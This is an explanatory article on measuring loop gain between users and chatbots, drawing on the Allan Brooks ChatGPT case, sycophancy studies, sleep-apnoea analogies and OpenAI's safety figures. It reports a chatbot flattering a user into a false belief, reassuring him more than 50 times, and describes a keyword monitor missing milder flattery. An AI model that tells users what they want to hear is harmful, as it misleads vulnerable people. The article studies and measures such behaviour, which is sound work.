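# Measuring whether an intervention weakens a human-AI feedback loop or only lowers its symptoms

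## What is loop gain in a feedback loop between people and an AI assistant?

A feedback loop is a process whose output returns as part of its own input. A person and an AI chatbot form one whenever the chatbot's reply changes what the person writes next, and that message changes the chatbot's next reply. Loop gain measures the strength of such a loop. It is the size of a small disturbance after one trip round the loop, divided by its original size. Engineers have long used it to predict whether an amplifier will stabilise or oscillate. It matters for AI assistants because a developer's fix to stop a chatbot from reinforcing users' false beliefs can make the visible behaviour rarer without weakening the loop that regenerates it. Few studies have directly measured the loop gain between people and chatbots.

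### One trip round the loop

In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter who lives near Toronto, spent about 300 hours over 21 days talking to ChatGPT about a mathematical discovery that did not exist. DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*, a syndicated New York Times analysis of the transcript, shows that it started when Brooks asked for a simple explanation of pi after watching a video with his son. He then remarked that physicists seemed to be taking a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional universe, and ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". As Brooks offered more ideas, ChatGPT described a vague one about time and mathematics as revolutionary. Brooks, who had not finished high school, asked whether he sounded delusional. ChatGPT replied that he was "not even remotely crazy" and listed people without degrees who had changed the world.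 He asked for more than 50 such reality checks, and ChatGPT reassured him each time.

One trip around this loop has two steps. First, Brooks writes a message with a certain amount of conviction, and ChatGPT generates a reply that validates it to some degree. Second, the reply leads Brooks to write his next message with more conviction.

The *level* is how often or how strongly the undesired behaviour occurs at a given time, such as how firmly Brooks believed in his formula on a particular day. The *drive* is whatever starts the behaviour from outside the loop, which for Brooks included the video and his existing doubts about physics. A *path gain* is how much one part of the loop changes in response to a unit change in another. The *loop gain* is the size of a disturbance after one full trip around the loop, divided by its original size.

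Suppose a researcher rates the user's conviction and the chatbot's validation from 0 to 100. If a 10-point rise in conviction produces an 8-point rise in validation, the user-to-chatbot path gain is 0.8. If a 10-point rise in validation produces a 5-point rise in the user's next expression of conviction, the chatbot-to-user path gain is 0.5. A 10-point rise in conviction therefore raises validation by 8 points, which raises the user's next expression of conviction by 4 points. The loop gain is the product of the two path gains, 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

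Path gains depend on the scales the researcher picks. Rating validation from 0 to 10 instead would change the 0.8 to 0.08 and the 0.5 to 5, but their product, the loop gain, would still be 0.4. The loop gain has no units, which is one reason to prefer it as a measure.

*Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) uses the same product in a mathematical model of delusional spirals. The model multiplies an "echo gain", how closely the assistant mirrors the user's current belief, by a "flattery gain", the user's appetite for agreement. If either gain is zero, there is no feedback. The model is theoretical, and the paper does not fit it to conversations.

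### The simplest model

Let x(t) be the level after t trips round the loop, g the loop gain, and u a drive that adds the same amount on every trip. Then:

x(t+1) = g x(t) + u

Each trip passes on a share g of the previous level and adds some fresh drive. Starting from zero, the level after one trip is u, after two trips u + gu, and after three u + gu + g²u. After n trips it is:

x(n) = u (1 + g + g² + … + gⁿ⁻¹)

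To add up this geometric series, call the bracket S. Multiplying S by g moves every term along by one place, so in S − gS everything cancels except 1 − gⁿ. Hence S = (1 − gⁿ)/(1 − g). When g lies between 0 and 1, gⁿ shrinks towards zero as the trips go on, and the level settles at:

x* = u / (1 − g)

With a drive of 10 and a loop gain of 0.4, the steady level is 10/0.6, or about 16.7. The drive contributes 10 of this and the loop adds the other 6.7. The starting point stops mattering in the long run, because only a fraction gⁿ of it is left after n trips around the loop.

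The formula becomes very sensitive as g approaches 1. The figures below are arithmetic from the model, with no measurements behind them.

| Loop gain g | Steady level with a drive of 10 | Left of a single 10-point disturbance after five trips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 16.7 | 0.1 |
| 0.8 | 50 | 3.3 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 5.9 |
| 1 | none; the level rises by 10 on every trip | 10 |
| 1.1 | none; the level rises faster and faster | 16.1 |

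When g = 1, dividing by 1 − g is undefined. Every term of the series equals 1, so the level after n trips is n times u and rises for as long as the drive lasts. A single disturbance never dies out, even if the drive stops. When g is above 1, each trip amplifies the effect, so one stray remark can grow into a large effect without further outside input.

Real conversations don't follow the linear model that far. A person can't become more than certain of a belief, and people get tired. g may also change as a conversation escalates, which can create thresholds and more than one stable state. The model is most useful for small disturbances around a particular state of the conversation.

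### When there are more than two paths

A user's earlier messages influence her later ones, whatever the chatbot replies. The chatbot's earlier replies also influence its later ones, because they stay in the text from which it generates the next reply. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) includes both kinds of self-influence in its statistical model of real chat logs.

With self-influence in play, no single product describes the loop. Part of a rise in the user's conviction comes back through the chatbot and part through the user's own earlier words, and the returning pieces then feed each other. A matrix keeps track of this. It is a grid of path gains, with a row for each part that receives an influence and a column for each part that exerts one. Here is an invented example:

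| | From the user's conviction | From the chatbot's validation |
|---|---|---|
| To the user's next conviction | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| To the chatbot's next validation | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Suppose a disturbance has raised conviction by 3 points and validation by 4. One step later, conviction is up by 0.5 × 3 + 0.3 × 4 = 2.7 points and validation by 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 4 = 3.6. Both have shrunk to 90% of their previous values, and they will shrink by the same factor at each later step. Any other starting mixture moves towards the same 3-to-4 proportion and then shrinks at this rate too. The common factor, 0.9, is an eigenvalue of the matrix, and the size of the largest eigenvalue is called the spectral radius. The spectral radius replaces g here and has the same threshold of 1.

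The example also shows that a partial measurement can greatly underestimate a loop's strength. A researcher who looked only at the two paths between the speakers would multiply 0.4 by 0.3, get 0.12, and conclude that the loop was weak, even though the spectral radius is 0.9.

Spectral radius is measured per step and loop gain per trip around the loop, so the two figures can differ for the same loop. The earlier loop, with path gains of 0.8 and 0.5 and no self-influence, has a loop gain of 0.4 and a spectral radius of about 0.63. A full trip takes two steps, so its loop gain is the square of its spectral radius.

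*AI Contagion in Social Networks* (Bos and Bosi, 2026) applies this mathematics to errors that an AI system introduces into a network of people. If the input of errors is constant, their steady level is (I − M)⁻¹ times that input, where M is the matrix and I is the identity matrix. The formula has the same form as u/(1 − g), with I in place of 1. It holds only when the spectral radius of M is below 1; otherwise the errors grow without bound. Bos and Bosi liken (I − M)⁻¹ to the Keynesian multiplier, in which one person's spending becomes another's income.

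### Reinforcing and correcting feedback

The loop between Brooks and ChatGPT was *reinforcing* because more conviction brought more validation, which brought more conviction. Engineers call this positive feedback, though "positive" does not mean good. A familiar example is the squeal of a microphone placed too near its own loudspeaker. In a *correcting* loop, or negative feedback, a disturbance comes back with the opposite sign and is counteracted, as when a thermostat turns the heating down in a warm room.

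A chatbot could also be part of a correcting loop. If its replies became more sceptical as a user's claims became wilder, and the user took the scepticism seriously, g would be negative. At g = −0.5, the steady level would be u/1.5, or two thirds of the drive. But a sceptical chatbot does not guarantee a correcting loop, because the sign of a loop is the product of the signs of its paths. If the user becomes more convinced when contradicted, both paths are negative, so their product is positive and the loop is reinforcing.

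The term "loop gain" can confuse readers who know it from engineering, where it mostly describes correcting loops. The designer of an amplifier or a cruise control usually wants a high loop gain, because the loop divides the effect of a disturbance by 1 plus the gain. In a spiral between a user and a chatbot, the divisor is 1 minus the gain, so a high gain is dangerous because the effect of a disturbance grows as the gain rises toward 1.

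Donella Meadows, a systems theorist, ranked places to intervene in a system by effectiveness and placed the gain of reinforcing loops above the strength of correcting loops. On that view, a developer should reduce the loop's gain before adding safeguards that counteract its effects. The ranking is a rule of thumb, and Meadows called the list a work in progress.

### Sycophancy and the user-to-chatbot path

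Researchers usually explain the user-to-chatbot path by *sycophancy*, an AI's tendency to tell users what they want to hear even when it is inaccurate or against their interests. Much sycophancy seems to come from reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which people rate sample replies and developers adjust the model to produce more replies like those that score well. Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Echo Chamber of One* that raters prefer answers that match their own beliefs, whether or not those answers are correct.

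Published rates of sycophancy depend heavily on the definition. According to Au Yeung and colleagues, the benchmark SycEval found that models abandoned a correct answer to agree with a user's wrong one in 14.66% of cases. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) cites the same work for a rate of 50% to 70% for sycophantic replies in general. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) found markers of sycophancy in more than 80% of the chatbots' messages in the logs of 19 users who reported psychological harm.

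All of these figures are levels. A path gain measures change, in this case how much more a chatbot validates a user who becomes more convinced. A chatbot that gave the same lavish praise to every message, whether the user sounded doubtful or certain, would have a high level of flattery but a user-to-chatbot path gain of zero.

Chandra and colleagues simulated a perfectly rational user talking to a chatbot for 100 rounds, with 10,000 conversations at each setting. In one version, the chatbot had a set probability of picking whichever claim best supported the opinion the user had just expressed, true or not. In another, it had the same probability of picking a claim at random, which removed the user's influence on the chatbot's choice. The random chatbot still misled some users, but the sycophantic one drove users to 99% confidence in a falsehood significantly more often at every probability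 above zero. When it was always sycophantic, it did so in half of all conversations. The difference between the two versions' rates is roughly what feedback adds to the effect of misinformation alone.

Warning the simulated user about sycophancy lowered the rate of spirals but did not eliminate them. This counts against the assumption in Ghosh and colleagues' model that an informed user's flattery gain is about zero.

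### Three time scales

Within a conversation, each exchange of messages is one trip around the loop, and the text of the conversation carries the disturbance forward. Brooks escaped when he described his theory to Google's Gemini in a new chat, and Gemini put the chance that it was true close to zero. But according to DT Next, when journalists gave excerpts of the existing conversation to a Gemini model and to Anthropic's Claude, both continued it much as ChatGPT had.

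The disturbance carries over from one session to the next through the user's memory and the product's. In February 2025, OpenAI introduced a feature that lets ChatGPT draw on earlier chats, so opening a new chat no longer clears everything. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) links stored user profiles to more frequent agreement in some models, but not in Llama 4 Scout, perhaps because it was poor at building profiles. A stored profile and a long chat history could each have this effect, and *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) varies them separately to distinguish the two.

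A still slower loop runs through retraining. Users reward agreeable replies with good ratings and repeat visits, developers train the next model partly on such signals, and the new model then draws more of the same approval. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT so flattering that users complained, and the company withdrew it within days. Retraining can also spread a disturbance from one group of users to people who never talked to the earlier model. Each time scale has its own loop gain, and a low gain at one doesn't mean the gain is low at the others.

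### Mutual belief amplification and the dispute over cause

A *folie à deux* is a psychiatric condition in which two people share a delusion and reinforce it in each other. In *Technological folie à deux*, published in *Nature Mental Health*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) hypothesize that a similar loop forms between users and chatbots, which they call "bidirectional belief amplification". In their account, users prefer information that confirms what they already think, and chatbots are sycophantic and adapt to whatever the conversation contains. They expect the effect to be strongest in people who are isolated or already prone to psychosis, but describe many aspects of the proposal as speculative.

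They also tested it in simulation, with one copy of GPT-4o-mini playing the user and another playing the chatbot. Each ten-turn conversation opened with a worker who suspected that colleagues had deliberately left them out of lunch. A third copy rated every message for paranoia from 1 to 10. Across 300 conversations, a one-point difference in the chatbot's paranoia was associated with a 0.374-point difference in the user's next message, and the figure in the other direction was 0.450.

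If these are treated as path gains, their product is about 0.17, so roughly a sixth of a disturbance would return after one trip around the loop. The article does not report this product, and it is a poor guide to real users because no human took part and the experimenters had instructed some of the chatbots to reinforce paranoia. It also leaves out self-influence, which the regressions accounted for separately.

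Researchers disagree about whether real conversations contain a causal loop at all. Mehta and colleagues describe, and then test, the alternative view that a chatbot has little or no effect on the course of a user's delusion, much as radio and television supplied the content of earlier delusions without necessarily causing them. The disagreement is about the size of the chatbot-to-user path gain. If it is close to zero, so is the loop gain, however faithfully the chatbot echoes the user. Making the chatbot less sycophantic would then change the transcript but not the user's belief.

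Au Yeung and colleagues consider the causal claim unproven, since the evidence so far consists of media reports, case reports and early observational data. Brooks's case is also inconclusive. A psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of his chats saw signs of a manic episode and thought his cannabis use was significant, while his own therapist did not think he was psychotic. The most direct test would be to vary a chatbot's behaviour and see who becomes deluded, but it would be unethical. Researchers therefore have to look for the chatbot-to-user path in milder beliefs, simulated users or records of past conversations.

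## Why can the symptoms fall while the loop stays as strong?

The steady level, u/(1 − g), depends on both the drive u and the loop gain g, but a count of symptoms measures only the level. With a drive of 2 and a loop gain of 0.8, the level settles at 2/0.2 = 10, which might represent 10 replies in every 100 that validate a false belief. A developer could lower that number to 5 in several ways, which would leave the loop in very different conditions.

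### Three fixes with the same reading

The developer could halve the drive from 2 to 1, perhaps by ending an advertising campaign that attracted people with secret theories of physics, and the level would fall to 1/0.2 = 5. The developer could instead retrain the chatbot so that its validation depends less on how convinced the user sounds. If that cut the loop gain from 0.8 to 0.6, the level would also fall to 5, since 2/0.4 = 5. Or the developer could filter words such as "revolutionary" out of replies. If the monitor finds bad replies by searching for those words, and half of the bad replies now flatter the user in milder language, the monitor counts 5 while users still receive 10.

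The figures below are arithmetic from the linear model.

| | No fix | Drive halved | Gain cut | Half the cases hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Loop gain | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Level on the monitor | 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| True level | 10 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| True level after one more unit of drive | 15 | 10 | 7.5 | 15 |
| True level after the gain rises by 0.1 | 20 | 10 | 6.7 | 20 |
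| Left of a single 10-point disturbance after five trips | 3.3 | 3.3 | 0.8 | 3.3 |

Each unit of drive adds 1/(1 − g) to the level, where g is the loop gain. That is 5 at a gain of 0.8 and 2.5 at 0.6, so a new source of false beliefs raises the level twice as much if the developer only halved the drive, leaving the gain at 0.8, as it does if they cut the gain to 0.6. The difference grows if the gain later rises. If a new memory feature adds 0.1 to the gain, the level rises to 1/0.1 = 10 with the drive halved, which erases the whole improvement, compared with 2/0.3, or about 6.7, with the gain cut.

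The comparison of extra drive assumes that all of the new unit reaches the loop. That is true if the developer removed one source of drive and a different one appears. If the fix instead halves every outside influence, including new ones, only half of the extra unit reaches the loop and it adds only 2.5, the same as under the gain cut. The loop would still be as vulnerable to a rise in gain as it was before the fix, and a disturbance already inside it would fade just as slowly.

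Hidden cases are harder to spot than the table suggests. If the monitor misses half the cases, one more unit of drive raises the true level from 10 to 15 but the monitor's reading from 5 to 7.5, just as it would if the developer had cut the gain. An analyst who watched only how the count reacted to a surge of new users could mistake missed cases for a weaker loop. The speed of recovery distinguishes the two. Halving every reading doesn't change the ratio between successive readings, so the part due to a disturbance still shrinks to 80% of its previous size on each trip around the loop, compared with 60% after a real cut in gain. This test works only if the monitor misses a constant share of cases. If it misses more as conversations escalate, the ratio is wrong too.

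A single reading of 5 therefore fits any drive u and gain g for which u = 5(1 − g). A drive of 5 with no loop would produce it, and so would a drive of 0.5 with a gain of 0.9.

### A weaker loop behind an unchanged count

The loop can also weaken while the symptoms stay the same. Suppose the developer cuts the gain from 0.8 to 0.6 in the same month that a popular video sends many more people to the chatbot with a false theory, doubling the drive from 2 to 4. The level is 4/0.4 = 10, just as before. The developer might conclude that the retraining had failed and reverse it, which would raise the level to 4/0.2 = 20.

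Running both versions at the same time and randomly assigning users to them would prevent this error, because both groups would have the same drive. The old version would show 20 and the new one 10. This would show that 1 − g had doubled, but not the gain itself, since cutting g from 0.8 to 0.6 or from 0.5 to zero would have the same effect. The conclusion also depends on the new version leaving the drive unchanged.

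### Sleep apnoea, where researchers measure both

In obstructive sleep apnoea, the throat repeatedly narrows or closes during sleep. Doctors grade its severity by the number of breathing interruptions per hour, which measures the level of symptoms. Researchers also measure the loop gain of the system that controls breathing, so they can compare treatments on both measures.

Deacon-Diaz and Malhotra (2018) describe the loop that controls breathing in *Inherent vs. Induced Loop Gain Abnormalities in Obstructive Sleep Apnea*. When breathing slackens, carbon dioxide builds up in the blood. Sensors in the brainstem and the arteries of the neck respond by deepening breathing, which lowers the carbon dioxide. This loop is a correcting one, unlike the reinforcing loop between a user and a flattering chatbot, but it causes trouble because the correction comes late. Blood normally takes about seven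 seconds to travel from the lungs to the sensors in the neck, and the response can't take effect at all while the throat is blocked. The sleeper then keeps breathing hard after the carbon dioxide has returned to normal, and it drops too low. During non-REM sleep, a fall of only 3 to 6 mmHg, from a normal value of around 40, can stop the drive to breathe. The muscles that hold the throat open also relax, a vulnerable throat closes, and the cycle begins again.

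Loop gain here is the breathing response divided by the disturbance that caused it, and the threshold is still 1. The steady-level formula doesn't apply, because the delay makes the correction oscillate instead of build up. But the gain is still the product of two path gains, which are how strongly breathing responds to carbon dioxide and how strongly carbon dioxide responds to breathing.

The standard treatment, continuous positive airway pressure (CPAP), blows air through a mask to hold the throat open. It reliably eliminates the obstructive events while the patient uses it (Oh and Choi, 2026, *Precision Pharmacotherapy for Obstructive Sleep Apnea*). To see whether it also changes the loop, Deacon, Sands and colleagues (2018, *Daytime loop gain is elevated in obstructive sleep apnea*) tested eight men with the condition and seven without it, matched for age, height and weight. They raised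 and lowered the carbon dioxide in the inhaled air in an irregular pattern and measured how breathing responded. Loop gain was 0.28 in the patients and 0.16 in the others. They found no change in the patients' loop gain after two or six weeks of CPAP.

Eight patients are too few to rule out a modest fall. The men were also awake during the tests, and the method measures the response to carbon dioxide but not to low oxygen. Deacon-Diaz and Malhotra think this omission of low oxygen may matter, because repeated drops in oxygen seem to make the sensors more reactive. In other studies, sensitivity to low oxygen decreased after a month of CPAP, and the response to low oxygen and high carbon dioxide combined decreased after several months. So the symptoms may help to keep the gain high, and suppressing them for long enough may lower it.

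Opening the throat with CPAP can expose a loop gain that is still high. In *Enhanced expiratory rebreathing space for high loop gain sleep apnea treatment*, Quinn, Thomas and Heckman (2023) describe patients who start CPAP and then develop central apnoeas, pauses in which the throat is open but the body makes no effort to breathe. They attribute these pauses to treating only the airway when the control of breathing is also unstable.

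Acetazolamide, a drug that makes the blood slightly more acidic, acts on the loop itself. Edwards, Sands and colleagues (2012), in *Acetazolamide improves loop gain but not the other physiological traits*, gave it to 13 patients for a week. They measured loop gain by lowering the CPAP pressure for three minutes at a time and dividing the overshoot in breathing by the reduction before it. Median loop gain fell from 3.4 to 2.0, or about 40%, and events outside rapid-eye-movement sleep fell from 50 to 24 an hour. The drug did not significantly change how easily the throat collapsed, how well its muscles responded or how readily the patients woke. Events tended to fall more in patients whose loop gain fell more (correlation 0.66). The study compared the same patients on and off the drug, without a placebo.

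The often-quoted 38% fall in events comes from *Acetazolamide for OSA and Central Sleep Apnea* (2020), which pooled 28 studies in which 542 people took the drug, with a median treatment of six days. About half of the studies were on obstructive apnoea and half on central apnoea. The 40% fall in gain comes from different patients, so the two figures don't show that events and gain fall in step. *Effects of acetazolamide on control of breathing in sleep apnea patients* (Schmickl, Landry and colleagues, 2021) pooled results on loop gain from only two studies and found an average fall of 26%, with a 95% confidence interval from zero to 45%.

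Schmickl and colleagues also worked out which half of the loop the drug changes. It makes patients breathe more at rest, and at that higher rate an extra breath removes less carbon dioxide. The gain of the path from breathing to carbon dioxide fell by 32%, and they found no clear change in the path from carbon dioxide to breathing. Weakening one path was enough to weaken the whole loop, as it would be in a loop between a user and a chatbot.

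| Treatment | Events | Loop gain | Evidence on gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPAP | Almost none during use | No change found after 2 and 6 weeks | 8 patients, tested awake |
| Acetazolamide, Edwards and colleagues | Down 52% outside rapid-eye-movement sleep | Down 41% | 13 patients, one week, no placebo |
| Acetazolamide, pooled studies | Down 38% | Down 26% | 2 studies |

It isn't safe to infer the gain from the type of treatment. In the randomised trial *Acetazolamide as an Add-on Therapy Following Barbed Reposition Pharyngoplasty*, patients who took the drug after throat surgery did significantly better than those who had surgery alone, but the trial found no significant change in loop gain, even though acetazolamide is known for lowering it. The estimate of loop gain may have been too imprecise to detect the change, or the benefit may have come partly through another mechanism.

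The measured loop gain also depends heavily on the method. Deacon-Diaz and Malhotra cite values of 0.33 to 0.42 from one technique and 0.7 to 10.6 from the pressure-drop technique that Edwards and colleagues used. The threshold of 1 applies to swings at the loop's own rhythm, and a three-minute pressure drop measures a slower response, so a reading of 2.0 doesn't mean that the patient's breathing is unstable. Researchers can compare gains before and after treatment if they use one method throughout, but they can't compare one laboratory's figure with another's. The same will apply to chatbots.

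Even in this field, large trials mostly count events. Oh and Choi describe a trial of sultiame, a drug related to acetazolamide, in which 298 adults took a placebo or one of three doses for 15 weeks. Events fell by up to 35% relative to placebo. Smaller physiological studies had shown that sultiame lowers loop gain, but the trial did not select patients for high loop gain.

### OpenAI's figures are levels

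Chatbot developers publish the equivalent of the hourly event count. OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) that sycophantic replies had fallen from 14.5% to less than 6% on prompts written to elicit them. It had trained the model not to over-agree, using examples that would normally lead to over-agreement. That training could well have lowered the user-to-chatbot path gain, but the percentages can't show whether it did.

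Suppose half of the test prompts came from doubtful users and half from convinced ones, and the old model was sycophantic towards 10% of the doubtful users and 19% of the convinced ones, an average of 14.5%. A new model could lower the average to 5.5% with rates of 1% and 10%, or with rates of 5% and 6%. In the first case, the model still becomes 9 points more sycophantic when the user sounds convinced, as the old one did, while in the second the difference is only 1 point. OpenAI could distinguish these cases by giving the model the same claim with different degrees of conviction and reporting the rate for each.

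OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) has more detailed figures, for an update to GPT‑5 in October of that year. The company estimated that replies falling short of its standards had become 65% rarer in conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems, 65% rarer in those about suicide and self-harm, and about 80% rarer in those showing emotional reliance on the chatbot. These estimates come from real use. On difficult test conversations, the share of acceptable replies rose as follows:

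| Topic | August 2025 version of GPT‑5 | October 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 27% | 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% |

Missed cases could account for part of the improvement. OpenAI acknowledges that its detection system misses some relevant conversations and flags some harmless ones, and that future measurements may not be comparable with past ones because its methods keep changing. But clinicians who rated replies to hard cases found 39% to 52% fewer undesired replies from the newer model than from the older GPT‑4o. They agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. Their ratings don't depend on the automated graders, so a change in measurement is unlikely to explain the whole improvement.

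All of this concerns the chatbot's replies. OpenAI also estimated that 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, but it didn't give separate estimates for before and after the update. Even a fall in that share would not have shown that the loop had weakened, since fewer people might have already had such symptoms when they came to the chatbot. OpenAI came closest to measuring the loop's dynamics when it tested long conversations in which users asked for self-harm instructions. The new model's replies stayed safe more reliably as these conversations went on. This is encouraging because a strong loop would tend to make late replies worse than early ones, but a model can also stay safe throughout because it refuses such requests regardless of what came before.

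Newer figures are also rates of safe replies. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses in long test conversations improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. OpenAI trained ChatGPT to become more careful as warning signs accumulate, and gave it short notes about earlier conversations when they are relevant to a serious risk. This growing caution would make the user-to-chatbot path gain negative, but the published percentages don't measure that gain, and the work doesn't cover delusions. In September 2026 OpenAI again compared two models by how safely they respond, this time GPT‑6 Astra and GPT‑5.6 Sol. Anthropic's recovery tests, which give a model a conversation that has already gone wrong, come closer to measuring the chatbot's half of the loop.

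### Is a permanent suppressor good enough?

It is reasonable to object that the strength of the loop doesn't matter if the level of validation stays low. Loop gain harms users only through the validation they receive. If a developer can keep that level low permanently, the strength of the underlying loop may interest only researchers.

Sleep medicine strongly supports this objection. Doctors recommend CPAP first for moderate to severe apnoea, whether or not it changes the loop. Someone who wears the mask every night is probably better off than the patients in Edwards and colleagues' study, who had a lower gain but still had 24 events an hour. A weak loop also doesn't guarantee a low level, because the drive alone can keep the level high.

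A suppressor is good enough if it stays on wherever people use the product and neither the drive nor the gain rises beyond what it can handle. Someone also has to measure the true level, or the suppressor may be no better than the filter that hid half the cases. A simple safeguard against a narrow problem can meet these conditions. If the loop gain is already small, reducing it also has little benefit.

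Keeping a suppressor in place is often difficult. Oh and Choi note that a substantial proportion of patients decline CPAP when doctors first adjust it for them, or give it up within the first years. Chatbot developers face similar pressure from customers. OpenAI warned in its GPT‑5 announcement that reducing sycophancy can reduce user satisfaction, and The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback* describes how the company then made the model friendlier because users found it too cold. OpenAI's internal tests showed no increase in flattery, so the company hadn't removed a suppressor, but the change shows how quickly a developer may revise a chatbot's manner when users dislike it. Users can also take a conversation to another company's chatbot that lacks the suppressor.

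In the linear model, if either of the two real fixes, the halved drive or the lower gain, stops working for five trips round the loop, the level climbs from 5 to about 8.4. The climb is the same because the two loops are identical without a fix. Five trips after the fix is restored, the level is about 5.3 if the fix lowers the gain, but still 6.1 if it only halves the drive. Withdrawal tests, which switch a fix off on purpose, can show how far the level depends on it.

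The average level also doesn't show how bad the worst periods are. Suppose each trip around the loop adds a random disturbance with a standard deviation of 1, and neither fix makes these disturbances smaller. With a gain of g, each trip multiplies the variance of the level by g² and adds 1, so the variance settles at 1/(1 − g²). The standard deviation is then 1.67 at a gain of 0.8 and 1.25 at a gain of 0.6. Both loops average 5, but the one with the higher gain swings a third more widely, and each bad spell lasts longer. If serious harm happens mainly in extreme episodes, as the case of Allan Brooks suggests it might, two products with the same average level can hurt different numbers of people.

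The CPAP studies leave open the possibility that suppression also weakens the loop. If months without apnoeas make the breathing sensors less reactive, months without flattery might make a user less inclined to trust it, which would lower the gain as well as the level. No comparable measurement exists for chatbot users, so a developer relying on this effect would have to measure the gain again after the suppressor had been in place for some time.

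## How does a deliberate disturbance reveal the loop gain?

A researcher can't tell from a count of bad replies whether the loop is weak and the drive strong, or the reverse. To find out, the researcher can run a perturbation test, which means adding a disturbance of known size and measuring how much of it returns through the loop. The researcher changes one thing at a known moment and compares what follows with otherwise identical conversations that lack the change.

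In the simplest model, the level in an undisturbed conversation follows x(t+1) = g x(t) + u, where g is the loop gain and u is the drive. A disturbed conversation follows the same rule from a different starting point. The drive is the same in both, so subtracting the undisturbed level from the disturbed one cancels it. The remaining excess, e(t), follows e(t+1) = g e(t), so its decay depends only on the gain.

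### The test step by step

The researcher first chooses a variable and decides what counts as one trip round the loop. The variable could be the user's conviction, which a grader rates from 0 to 100 in each message, and one trip could be a chatbot reply plus the user's next message.

The researcher then brings a conversation to a chosen point, such as the tenth message, and makes many copies of it. In a randomly chosen half of the copies, the user's next message expresses 10 points more conviction. This one-time increase is the pulse, and the copies without it are controls. After that, both sides respond as they normally would. Copying is easy with simulated users, but with real people the researcher would have to randomly assign different people to the two groups and accept more noise.

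After each trip, the researcher averages conviction in each group and subtracts the control average from the disturbed one. These figures are arithmetic from the linear model, for a loop whose gain falls from 0.8 to 0.6 after an intervention:

| Trips after the pulse | Excess before the intervention | Excess after it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 8 | 6 |
| 2 | 6.4 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 5.1 | 2.2 |
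| 4 | 4.1 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 3.3 | 0.8 |
| Total until it dies out | 50 | 25 |

The loop gain g is the ratio of each excess to the previous one, which is 0.8 in the first column and 0.6 in the second. The researcher can also calculate g from the total excess. A pulse of size P adds up to P(1 + g + g² + …) = P/(1 − g), so g = 1 − P/total. This gives 1 − 10/50 = 0.8 before the intervention and 1 − 10/25 = 0.6 after it.

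Stopping the test too early makes the total too low. After five trips, the first column adds up to only 36.9, which would give a gain of 0.73, and the second adds up to 23.8, which would give 0.58. Stopping early cuts more from the stronger loop's total, so a short test makes the intervention look less effective than it was. If the decay is steady, the researcher can estimate the missing part by multiplying the last excess by g/(1 − g). For the first column, this is 3.3 × 4, or about 13.

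### When the two readings disagree

Suppose the developer's fix halves every outside influence, including the pulse, but leaves the loop alone. A pulse of 10 then enters as 5, and the excess runs 5, 4, 3.2, 2.6 and so on, totaling 25. An analyst who used the intended 10 in the formula would get a gain of 1 − 10/25 = 0.6 and wrongly conclude that the fix had weakened the loop. The decay still gives the correct gain, because each excess is 0.8 times the one before, as it was with the monitor that missed half of all cases. Measuring the pulse as it arrives and using that figure in the formula also gives 1 − 5/25 = 0.8.

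Self-influence causes another discrepancy. In the earlier matrix example, where the spectral radius was 0.9, a 10-point pulse to the user's conviction leaves an excess of 5 after one step, then 3.7, 3.2 and 2.8. The successive ratios are 0.5, 0.74, 0.86 and 0.89. The first ratio reflects only the user's persistence, because the effect of the pulse has not yet returned through the chatbot, and only the later ratios approach 0.9.

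Differences between users can produce the same rising pattern. If half of them have a gain of 0.9 and half a gain of 0.3, a pulse of 10 leaves an average excess of 6 after one trip, 4.5 after two and 3.8 after three. A researcher who stopped after one trip would report a gain of 0.6 and miss that a false belief fades slowly in half the users. Researchers can guard against this by following the pulse for several trips and analysing types of user separately.

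### Chance differences and the stochastic floor

Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so two copies of the same conversation drift apart even without a pulse. The *stochastic floor* is how much undisturbed runs differ by chance.

If a score can go up or down, as conviction can, chance differences average out over enough runs. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 10, and the researcher uses 200 disturbed runs and 200 controls both before and after the intervention, the standard error of each excess is 1 point. Suppose that two trips around the loop after the pulse, the excess is 6.4 before the intervention and 3.6 after it, a difference of 2.8 with a standard error of 1.4. These 800 conversations would be barely enough to detect the change from that one reading. Halving the pulse would quadruple the number needed. A larger pulse requires fewer conversations, but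 it may push the conversation across a threshold into a state with a different gain.

Averaging doesn't help if the researcher instead counts how often two runs end up in different places, because chance can only add to that count. The researcher has to measure how often control runs differ from each other and subtract that rate from the rate at which disturbed runs differ from controls.

Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, measured such a floor. GPT-4o-mini repeatedly continued a text for 30 steps, and each output was added to what the model read next. Kaplanski injected extra text at a fixed step and sorted the end states into clusters of similar content. Two undisturbed runs of the same prompt ended in different clusters about 35% of the time, which is the floor. When the injected text came from another run, and so looked like a natural continuation,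 disagreement levelled off at about 67%. The injection accounted for about 32 percentage points of this, less than half of the apparent effect. About 40 tokens, or roughly 30 words, were enough to raise disagreement to 50%, but only 15 points of that were above the floor.

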